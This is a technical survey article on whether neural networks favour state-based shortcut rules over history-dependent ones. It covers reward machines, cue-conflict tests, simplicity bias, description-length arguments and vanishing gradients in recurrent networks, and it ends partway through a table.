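# Do neural networks favor state-based shortcuts over history-dependent rules?

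## What makes a rule state-based or history-dependent?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. More than one rule fits any finite set of examples, so a network can match every example and still apply a different rule from the one its designer intended. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut if it fails when conditions change.

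A rule is state-based if its output depends only on the present state, and history-dependent if the same present state can produce different outputs after different histories. A ticket gate applies a state-based rule, because it opens for anyone who presents a valid ticket, whatever that person did earlier in the day. A football referee applies a history-dependent rule, because a second yellow card means a sending-off, so the penalty for the same foul depends on what happened earlier in the match. Many human judgements also depend on history, including whether a person owns the thing in their hands. If training tends to produce state-based rules even where someone intended a history-dependent one, networks trained on such judgements may get them systematically wrong. Whether training has that tendency is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because what counts as "the present state"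 depends on how someone chooses to describe the present.

### Observation, state and history

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the environment supplies a state, the agent chooses an action according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Most of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that once the present state and action are known, earlier events don't help predict what comes next. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy has this property, since the position on the board is enough to play well.

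An observation is what the agent or network receives at one moment. The history is the whole sequence of observations and actions up to now. The state is the description of the present situation that a rule is allowed to use, and it may contain more or less than the current observation.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on history. In a task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022), an agent moves around a flat two-dimensional area for up to 100 steps. A treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already entered a second zone and collected a key. The state contains only the agent's x and y coordinates, so it doesn't record whether the agent has the key. Two agents can therefore take the same action from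 the same spot in the treasure zone, and one receives a reward while the other receives zero. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) had already objected in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards.

Now add one bit to the state. Let *k* equal 0 at the start, switch to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stay at 1 from then on. The reward becomes

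R(x, y, k) = 1 if (x, y) lies in the treasure zone and k = 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is an ordinary Markovian reward. The new value of *k* depends only on its old value and the current position, so the rest of the history isn't needed. The treasure and its rewards are unchanged, but the state description is larger. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, makes the general point that the Markov property is a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state". *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. This reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but Markovian if the state also includes outstanding requests.

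Early and colleagues write the general form of the reward at each step as R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where s is the state, a is the action and h is hidden information that accumulates according to hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ). In the treasure task, h is the bit *k*. They say h can represent either a feature of the environment that the state omits or something in the mind of a person judging the agent's behaviour, whose reaction to each new event depends on what they have already watched.

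This enlargement can continue beyond one bit. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, treats a state as the output of a function Φ that summarises the history, and notes that using the entire history as the state, Φ(h) = h, is always sufficient "but not very useful". Every rule is then state-based, so the term no longer distinguishes one rule from another. Learning also suffers, because no state ever occurs twice and experience in one state tells the learner nothing directly about another. A useful state omits most of the history. Langdon, Song and Niv (2019), in *Uncovering the 'state'*, define states as classes of histories that call for the same future behaviour. In their example, an animal sees a green or a red light and later a lever, and is rewarded for pressing the lever after green or for not pressing it after red. The lever looks the same in both cases, but the animal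 needs two states for it. It does not need a separate state for every possible delay between light and lever, and would learn more slowly if it kept them.

So a claim that networks favour state-based rules is incomplete without a definition of the state. Experiments on networks usually define it as the current observation. Under that definition, the treasure rule is history-dependent for a network that receives only coordinates and state-based for one that also receives *k*.

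The treasure task can also be described as having a Markovian reward and an agent that cannot observe the full state. The true state is (x, y, k), but the agent observes only (x, y). This is partial observability, meaning that the current observation leaves out information the agent needs to act well. The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) write as ⟨S, O, A, r, p, ω, γ, μ⟩ in *Learning Reward Machines*. S, O and A are the sets of true states, observations and actions, r is the reward function, and p gives the probabilities of moving between states. ω(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s, γ discounts later rewards, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. An agent that knows the model can replace the history with a belief state, which gives the probability of each true state given everything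 observed so far. Sometimes a simpler summary is enough. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that observes only velocities but knows where it started, and recovers its position by adding up the velocities over time.

### Reward machines

A reward machine makes the extra memory explicit. It is a finite-state automaton, a device with a limited number of internal conditions, which reads events and keeps just enough memory of them to determine the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version over a set P of events as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

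- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. It can be empty.
- δᵤ takes the current machine state and the events that have just occurred, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number, the reward.

A separate labelling function L converts raw experience into events, for instance by reporting "key" when the agent's coordinates fall inside the key zone.

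For the treasure task, the machine has two states, u₀ for "no key" and u₁ for "has key", with a single arrow from u₀ to u₁ labeled "key". Every other event in u₀, including arrival at the treasure, gives a reward of 0 and leaves the machine in u₀. In u₁, the event "treasure" gives a reward of 1, every other event gives 0, and the machine never leaves. An agent that visits the treasure, then the key, then the treasure again receives 0, 0 and 1. The machine state holds the same information as the bit *k*. The reward is non-Markovian over positions but Markovian over pairs of position and machine state.

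A Markovian reward needs a machine with only one state, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, so the number of machine states gives a rough measure of how much history a rule requires. But a finite machine cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place. The number of states also depends on how the machine is defined. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) attaches rewards to machine states instead of transitions, and under that definition the treasure machine needs a third state for "has key and is at the treasure". Some algorithms learn such machines from data.

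An agent may need memory to obtain a reward efficiently, even when the reward itself can be computed without memory. In the cookie domain of *Learning Reward Machines*, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two others, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A machine with no memory can reproduce this reward exactly because the agent can detect when it eats the cookie. But a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, does badly because the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has already found empty. Toro Icarte and colleagues show a three-state machine that supports an optimal policy and a more detailed machine that also tracks where the cookie is. All three machines give the same rewards. Evidence that agents settle for memoryless policies is therefore not necessarily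 evidence about the rewards that networks learn.

### How networks receive the past

A feedforward network takes an input of fixed size and passes it once through a series of layers. If the input is only the current observation, the output cannot depend on anything earlier, whatever the weights are. A designer can change this by including some of the past in the input, either as the last few observations or as a ready-made summary such as *k*. Early and colleagues used as their baseline a feedforward network that predicted a reward for each step from that step's position and action alone, and then added up the predictions.

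A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it combines the hidden state with the new observation to produce an updated one, using the same weights every time. The hidden state serves as the network's summary of the history. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a common variety with gates that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each update. Early and colleagues trained LSTMs with a hidden state of just two numbers on the treasure task, and the best-performing design placed "key" and "no key" in separate regions of that two-dimensional space. It had learned the equivalent of the bit during training without being given it.

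A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives a whole window of observations at once. For each position in the window, its attention mechanism computes a weighted mixture of information from the other positions, or only from earlier ones in models that predict what comes next. The model can therefore access the moment when the agent picked up the key as directly as the latest step, if that moment is in the window, and doesn't have to preserve a summary of it through a long chain of updates. Since the entire window is input, one could call everything in it the present state. Calling a transformer's rule history-dependent only makes sense if each item in the window counts as one observation and the newest item as the current one.

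Gradient descent adjusts the weights in all three architectures. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each update is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small step size. If two rules give identical outputs on every training example, they have identical loss, so which one the network learns depends on other things, such as its architecture, its starting weights and which patterns lower the loss soonest.

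### Three claims that need separate tests

Discussions of networks and memory often run three claims together.

The *short-memory claim* is that information about early events fades from a trained network or never gets stored in usable form. The *current-cue claim* is that when something in the current observation and something in the past predict the target equally well, the network learns to base its output on the current observation. The *few-states claim* is that, among the rules that fit the data, training favours those that a machine with few memory states could carry out.

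A rule can require a short memory but many states, or the reverse. The treasure rule needs only two memory states, but the gap between key and treasure can last most of a 100-step episode. A rule that repeats the binary observation from five steps ago has a short gap but must store five bits, which takes 2⁵ = 32 states. A network whose only weakness is retaining information over time should find the five-step rule easier, while a network biased only toward few states should find the treasure rule easier.

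The current-cue claim can hold even when a network retains everything it has observed. A transformer with the whole episode in its window might still base its output on the newest observation, because that pattern lowered the loss first. The current-cue claim is harder to separate from the few-states claim. A rule about the current observation needs only one memory state, so both claims predict that it will win over a history-dependent rule. The claims differ when both candidate rules need memory and one needs less. In that case, the few-states claim predicts that the rule needing less memory will win, while the current-cue claim makes no prediction.

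Hutter's work gives one reason for the few-states claim. He scores each summary of the history by the number of bits needed to write down the resulting states and then the rewards given those states. In his worked example, the observations are coin flips and the reward depends on the last two. Over n steps, the score is about n bits for a summary that keeps two observations and about 2n bits for one that keeps only the latest or none. Each score also includes a term that grows with the logarithm of n, and this term is largest for the two-observation summary because it has more structure to learn. That summary therefore has the lowest score only when there is enough data. Ordinary gradient descent has no explicit score of this kind, so theory and experiment are needed to determine whether it behaves as if it did.

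Machine states may also be the wrong unit for a neural network. In another of Early and colleagues' tasks, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 per step afterwards. A finite-state machine needs about fifty states to count the steps, but a recurrent network can track time with a single number that rises steadily. The best LSTM design did represent time as position along a curve in its hidden state.

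### Preference and difficulty

Here, a network "prefers" one of two rules if, after training on data that fit both, its outputs on new inputs follow that rule more often than the other. Showing a preference therefore requires a cue-conflict test, which uses inputs on which the two rules disagree.

To test which kind of rule a network learns, the treasure task needs a state-based rule that also fits the training data. Suppose the agent also observes a lamp, which during training is lit exactly when the agent has the key. The state-based rule "give a reward at the treasure if the lamp is lit" then fits every training example, as does the intended rule about the key. In the test, the lamp no longer matches whether the agent has the key, so the two rules can give different rewards.

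| At the treasure | Lamp rule | Key rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training: key collected, lamp lit | 1 | 1 |
| Training: no key, lamp dark | 0 | 0 |
| Test: no key, lamp lit | 1 | 0 |
| Test: key collected, lamp dark | 0 | 1 |

A network that predicts 0 in both test rows has learned to require the key and the lamp together, and one that predicts 1 in both accepts either. These rules are also history-dependent, but a test with only one of the rows would misclassify them.

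Without the lamp, the task tests whether a network learns the history-dependent rule, not whether it favours that rule over a state-based one. Early and colleagues' feedforward baseline had a mean squared error of 7.76 when it predicted total reward on the key task, against 0.36 to 0.49 for the three LSTM designs. The baseline had no access to the past, so its failure is not evidence of what it would have favoured. Even a network with memory can fail for reasons unrelated to preference. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an object near the start of a maze, remember it, and choose the matching side at a distant junction. Three architectures with memory succeeded at chance level, 49 to 50 percent of the time. The researchers then added a bonus for encountering new observations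 within an episode, and every training run of those three architectures reached at least 68 percent. The networks could learn the history-dependent rule but had not been getting the experience they needed. The current observation at the junction also did not show which side was correct, so the networks had no successful state-based rule to favour.

Most of what researchers know about running cue-conflict tests comes from image recognition. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), small networks learned to classify images in which a symbol and a low-level statistical pattern both indicated the class. A network with 100 hidden units then classified 96 percent of images correctly from the pattern alone and 33 percent from the symbol alone. Networks did best when training and test images contained the same kind of cue, which suggests that they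 could learn the symbols when no other cue was available. Without this control, the difference in accuracy could reflect an inability to learn the symbols rather than a preference for the pattern. The experiment tested each cue separately, so it is not strictly a cue-conflict test.

Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using images that gave an object of one class the surface texture of another. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while the image network VGG-16 chose the texture 82.8 percent of the time. Later work has weakened this result. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) attributes it to the test images, in which the texture covers much of the picture, giving a stronger signal than the outline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On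 the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the images do not convey both cues recognisably, even to people. When they let networks answer with any label, average accuracy on the images was 4 percent for shape and 21 percent for texture. They also object to the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among answers that match either cue. A network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 percent.

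The lamp experiment is open to the same objections. The lamp stays visible while the agent holds the key, but the visit to the key zone may last only a single step, so a network that follows the lamp may be responding to how often it received each cue rather than when. A fair version would also show the lamp only briefly. It would train separate networks on each cue alone to check that both can be learned about equally well, and report how strongly the final network responds to each cue, along with the ratio between the two.

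## Does a bias toward simple functions imply a bias toward the present state?

Trained networks tend toward simple functions, but this does not by itself imply that they favor state-based rules. Researchers measure simplicity in several ways that can disagree, so a rule that needs no memory may not be simpler by every measure. The present observation is also sometimes harder to interpret than the past event that matters.

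### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by how far they generalise. An overfitted rule matches the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples too, and fails only when the data change systematically. The usual practice of testing a network on a random held-out part of the original data therefore can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

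In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their locations. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then rely on how common pneumonia was there.

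In their account, how easily a network learns a rule depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the location shortcut. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, also matters because it is already low once the network has found one predictor that works, which leaves little pressure to learn another.

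These examples have no time dimension. The corner of the picture and the metal token are both in the same image as the object, so the examples show networks using an easy cue instead of a hard one, but they don't show that the easy cue is usually the current one.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the class perfectly but some features are simpler than others. In one, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab" feature, whose range divides into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a network needs four thresholds to use it. They define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a decision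 boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled either the simple feature or all 49 complex ones across the test examples, which broke the link between those values and the class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored about 0.50 with the simple feature shuffled and 1.00 with the complex features shuffled. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complex features and reached 100 percent accuracy, so the networks had been able to learn them.

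The GRU result doesn't show a bias toward the present state. The researchers applied a random rotation that spread every feature across all 50 numbers, and the GRU then read those numbers ten at a time. The simple feature was therefore no more available at the last step than at the first, and the network had to accumulate it over the whole sequence. If the current observation is the latest ten numbers, the GRU learned a rule that was both simple and history-dependent.

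The preference also persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, 10 percent of the simple feature's values fell in a range that didn't distinguish the classes, which limited it to 95 percent accuracy, while 7-slab features still predicted the class perfectly. Fully connected networks trained on 40,000 examples used only the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new data, and a search over 180 combinations of training settings did not change this. Shah and colleagues also stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. Four image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone.

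### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The more available of two features may be the less predictive one. Their artificial examples contain two hidden features, a "core" one and a "shortcut" one. They raise a feature's availability by multiplying its signal by a larger number, and they can lower it by passing the feature through several layers of a random network, which the trained network then has to undo.

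When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. When the shortcut was right only 85 percent of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong, networks still relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier did. Adding layers increased this bias, and networks without nonlinear units showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

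a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0,

where a is the strength of a feature's signal and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. Strength and predictivity multiply, so a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other. In their set-up, 90 percent predictivity corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and 85 percent to μ ≈ 1.04. By this formula the less reliable feature has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. In a linear network the sensitivities are equal whatever the strengths.

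The same researchers found the effect in photographs of birds against land or water. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at classifying birds in unusual places. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability in such realistic datasets by how closely a feature's labels align with the patterns a given network learns fastest.

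Neither study used sequences, but what they studied has plausible counterparts in sequence tasks. In a recurrent network, an observation from ten steps ago goes through ten more nonlinear updates than a current one before it affects the output. These updates resemble the random layers that Hermann and colleagues used to make a feature harder to extract. Theorists have also proved that the training signal from distant events can shrink toward zero. Other things being equal, a past cue should therefore be less available than a current one. But the cues often differ in other ways. For example, the current cue may be a blurred face and the past one a clean yes-or-no signal.

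### How the preferred rule changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the competition between features with the minimum description length principle. According to this principle, the best rule is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Hutter's score for summaries of the history has the same structure. For a predictor p and N training examples, the expected cost that matters for the comparison is

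L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that p needs compared with the true probabilities. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. Simple rules therefore have the advantage when data are scarce and accurate rules when data are plentiful.

Take the treasure task with the lamp again, and suppose that the lamp is slightly faulty in training. The state-based rule about the lamp costs 100 bits and errs on 1 percent of examples. The history-dependent rule about the key costs 160 bits and never errs. A predictor that follows the lamp should give its own answer a probability of 0.99. Each correct answer then costs −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits and each error costs −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the average is

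0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per example.

The key rule starts 60 bits behind and gains 0.081 bits with every example. It has the lower total after 60 / 0.081 ≈ 740 examples. The number depends heavily on how often the lamp rule errs:

| Errors of the lamp rule in training | Extra bits per example | Examples before the key rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | about 210 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 740 |
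| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 5,300 |
| none | 0 | never |

In the last row, the lamp rule has a 60-bit advantage no matter how many examples of the same kind the network receives. To change that, the designer would have to add cases in which the lamp and the key disagree.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. Networks had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. A second experiment added small watermarks that revealed which of several sources an image came from and were complex but highly predictive. With enough data, networks relied less on the digit's shape and more on the watermarks, which would mislead them on images from a new source. So more data can also lead a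 network away from the intended rule. Across configurations, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which networks switched. The theory predicts a sharp jump, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the crossover.

To estimate L(p) in these experiments, the researchers train a network on one feature alone with increasing amounts of data and add up the extra bits it uses before its predictions settle. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. The theory is therefore good at predicting which of two features a network will use when it has both, but it can't show from first principles that history-dependent rules need more bits. That would require training networks on the lamp alone and on the key alone, then comparing their bit counts.

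In Shah and colleagues' dataset with the unreliable simple feature, about 4,000 of the 40,000 examples had an uninformative value, and each of these takes one bit to correct. If the description-length account is right, those networks must have needed over 4,000 more bits for the 7-slab features than for the simple one. That is possible, since a network that guesses at random on its first 4,000 examples has already used 4,000 bits, but Shah and colleagues did not measure the difference.

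Other training data can make a rule easier to learn. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main auxiliary to the front. They also trained the networks to copy statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause embedded in the middle, all 50 training runs failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it, although the question examples were the same. One explanation is that copying had already forced the network to track sentence structure, so using that structure for questions took little extra learning. Likewise, a network that already tracks the key for some other purpose might learn the key rule more easily. But a theory that assigns each rule a single level of difficulty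 doesn't explain why, with mixed training data, some of Qin and colleagues' runs settled on one rule and some on the other, depending only on the random starting point.

### No agreed measure of simplicity

Shah and colleagues count linear pieces, and Marty and colleagues count bits used during learning. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other measures of simplicity, including whether a small network can learn the function, whether its output changes slowly as the input changes, and the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Paren finds no consensus, but expects the measures to agree for most functions outside specially constructed cases.

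A rule that takes few memory states to compute can still be very hard for gradient descent to learn. One example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A machine with two memory states can answer it by switching state each time it reads a one. If only certain positions count, the machine also has to track its position in the string, which still takes few states. Paren uses this version, with the relevant positions hidden, because it is provably hard for networks to learn.

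*ALTA* (2024) compares transformers with two hand-written programs for parity. One has 7 rules and reads the string one symbol at a time. The other has 31 rules and adds up the ones, then checks whether the total is odd. The transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needs fewer layers. A transformer can perform only as many successive steps as it has layers, so updating a memory symbol by symbol takes many layers even when each update is trivial. This result is some evidence against the few-states claim, since the transformers didn't follow the program that resembles a small state machine.

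The choice of activation function matters too. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), transformers with random, untrained weights tended to generate repetitive, easily compressed sequences when they used ReLU units, while units based on sine or tanh functions favoured more complex sequences. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly treats simplicity bias as a property of the whole learning set-up. It also describes work by Mingard and colleagues in which the probability that a random network computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, though less so when the weights put the network in a chaotic regime.

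Paren compared transformers with ordinary feedforward networks on noisy parity tasks. The transformers handled noise better but had trouble with complex features, even highly predictive ones, while the feedforward networks improved steadily with more data. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

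Even a well-measured bias toward simple functions doesn't show that the simple function is correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between good generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, for which no such proof exists.

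### When memory is an added cost

The bit-counting picture gives a rough test for the step from "simple" to "state-based". Let *c*(now) be the cost of extracting the relevant cue from the current observation, *c*(past) the cost of extracting the relevant cue from an earlier one, and *c*(memory) the cost of keeping the result until it is needed. If both rules fit the training data perfectly, the state-based rule is simpler when

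*c*(now) < *c*(past) + *c*(memory).

This holds whenever the two cues are about equally easy to extract, because the history-dependent rule then needs memory as well. It also holds when the history-dependent rule contains the state-based one. "Give a reward at the treasure if the agent has collected the key" requires everything that "give a reward at the treasure" requires, plus a check for whether the agent has collected the key. If every agent in the training data happened to collect the key first, the shorter rule would fit the data perfectly, and the bias toward simple functions would select it.

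Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this kind in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, where they trained transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences. In half of the sequences, the probabilities depended only on the latest symbol, and in the other half they depended on the latest three. With an alphabet of three symbols, the first kind of sequence has a probability table with 3 rows and the second has one with 27. Any 3-row table can also be written as a 27-row table that ignores the two older symbols, so a sequence of the first kind fits both descriptions.

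Given such a sequence, the trained transformers based their predictions on the latest symbol, but they used three symbols when a sequence needed three. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian reasoning. The larger family of tables spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so it gives less probability to any one sequence that the smaller family fits equally well. However, the transformers had seen both kinds of sequence in training and were selecting between the two rules as they read a new one, so the experiment doesn't show which rule a network would learn by gradient descent if both fitted all the training data. Even to predict from the latest symbol, the transformer had to read the whole sequence to estimate the probabilities.

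*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) provides evidence about training itself. In it, a transformer learned to produce strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The model first learned that a's come before b's, and only later that the numbers must match. It needs only the latest symbol to continue a correct string in the right order, since the only letter that can follow a b is another b, but it has to count to match the numbers. The paper argues informally that the model learned the order rule first because that rule has lower Kolmogorov complexity.

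*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) reports a related sequence in transformers trained on ordinary text, which learned interactions among few words before interactions among many. But simplicity here depends on how many words interact, not how far apart they are, so a dependence between the first and last words of a paragraph is simple because it involves only two words.

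### When the past is easier to read than the present

The inequality reverses when the current cue is hard to extract and the past one is easy. Suppose a household robot is rewarded for putting away clean cups, and in training a cup was clean exactly when the robot had washed it. The state-based rule must recognise dirt in a camera image, under varied lighting and on cups of every shape. The history-dependent rule needs only one bit of memory, recording whether the robot has washed the cup. If the image rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and the action rule takes 50, a bias toward simple functions selects the action rule from the first example, and no amount of similar data changes that. Here the history-dependent rule is the shortcut, and it fails when somebody else washes the cup or dirties it again.

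Shah and colleagues' stacked images suggest that networks would behave this way, since the networks relied on an easy digit and completely ignored a harder photograph. Shah and colleagues did not test a version in which the digit appeared several steps before the photograph. The description-length account predicts that the network would still use the digit, unless remembering one bit was harder for it than telling cars from trucks.

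Deora and colleagues' test of GPT-4 comes closer. They gave the model examples that fitted both a simple rule, copying the first bit of a string, and a more complex one, taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. If each bit counts as one observation, the simple rule used the oldest observation and ignored the newest.

Repeating the previous action is another very simple rule that depends on history, as long as the agent's current observation doesn't include that action. Networks trained to imitate human drivers sometimes learn this rule, a failure researchers call the copycat problem. Counting steps can also be simple for a network, as it was for the LSTMs on the timed treasure task.

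### Simple ways of remembering

Some tasks are impossible without memory, so on those tasks a bias toward simplicity can affect only how the network remembers. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) examined three such tasks in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In one, the network receives occasional upward or downward pulses on three channels and must report the direction of the latest pulse on each. Once every channel has had a pulse, there are eight possible answers. Trained networks developed eight stable patterns of activity, one per answer, arranged like the corners of a cube. Activity stayed at one corner until a pulse pushed it to another. The stable patterns formed a ring in a task that required remembering an angle, and lines in a task that required adding up a noisy signal.

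For each task, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four scales of starting weights, and found essentially the same solution every time. They then trained more networks, penalising activity that linearly predicted the ordinary networks' activity. These networks still solved the tasks, but stored information in oscillations. They usually did somewhat worse than the ordinary networks under the training conditions, but better under some harder conditions. For example, one penalised network was clearly more accurate at recalling angles when the input was noisy and the delay took up most of the trial, but clearly less accurate when the delay was short.

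Once every channel has had a pulse, the ordinary solution to the pulse task uses as many stable patterns as the smallest machine for the task has states. Some methods for learning reward machines deliberately search for the smallest machine that fits the data. The result therefore supports a version of the few-states claim for recurrent networks, but not the idea that simplicity means forgetting. None of the three tasks included a cue in the current input that made memory unnecessary, so we don't know what those networks would have done with one.

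## Does gradient descent give recurrent networks short memories?

Qian and Pehlevan's tasks required memory, and the recurrent networks trained on them learned to remember. When a task doesn't force them to remember, gradient descent tends to give simple recurrent networks short memories, because it usually adjusts their response to recent inputs faster than their response to distant ones. The strength of this tendency depends on the starting weights, the length of training and how the network updates its hidden state.

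### Vanishing gradients

The simplest recurrent network has a single hidden number h and no nonlinearity:

hₜ = w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ, and ŷ = c h_T.

Here xₜ is the input at step t, ŷ is the output after the last step T, and u, w and c are the input, recurrent and output weights. An input j steps before the end contributes c wʲ u x to the output, because the network multiplies it by w at every later step.

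To update u, gradient descent computes how a small change in u would change the output. An input x from j steps back contributes c wʲ x to this. If w is 0.5 and j is 10, then wʲ is about 0.001, so this input has about a thousandth of the newest input's effect on the update. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If w is 1.1, wʲ instead grows to 2.6 after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100. The updates then become too large to be useful, so w has to be close to 1 to avoid both problems.

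In a network with many hidden units, w is a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue plays the same role. Nonlinear units also multiply the gradient at each step by the slope of their activation function. The slope of the common tanh function is never more than 1 and is close to 0 when a unit is near its maximum or minimum, so gradients usually shrink even faster.

### The short-memory theorem

Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, calculated how this affects learning in a linear recurrent network. The network's output is a weighted sum of past inputs, with a coefficient Lⱼ for the input j steps back (lag j). A convolution over time is also a weighted sum of past inputs, but its coefficients are themselves the weights, so training can change each one separately. With enough hidden units, the recurrent network can match any such convolution, so it can represent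 a long memory.

Emami and colleagues prove that as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, gradient descent trains the recurrent network exactly as it would train a convolution with coefficients Lⱼ = √ρⱼ θⱼ. Here θⱼ is a trainable weight and ρⱼ is a fixed number:

ρⱼ = ν_C(j ν_F ν_W^(j−1) + ν_W^j) + ν_F ν_W^j.

The network's weights start out random, with variance ν_F for the input weights, ν_W for the recurrent weights and ν_C for the output weights. The term that contains j comes from training the recurrent weights, which an input passes through j times before it reaches the output. The other two terms come from training the input weights and the output weights. The network is stable only if ν_W is below 1. Otherwise its output can grow without limit.

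ρⱼ is effectively the speed at which the network learns to use lag j. A gradient step changes θⱼ in proportion to √ρⱼ, and the change in Lⱼ is √ρⱼ times the change in θⱼ, so Lⱼ changes in proportion to ρⱼ. With ν_W = 0.5 and ν_C = ν_F = 1, the formula simplifies to ρⱼ = (j + 1)/2^(j−1). The table compares this case with ν_W = 0.9.

| Lag j | ρⱼ when ν_W = 0.5 | ρⱼ when ν_W = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
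| 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
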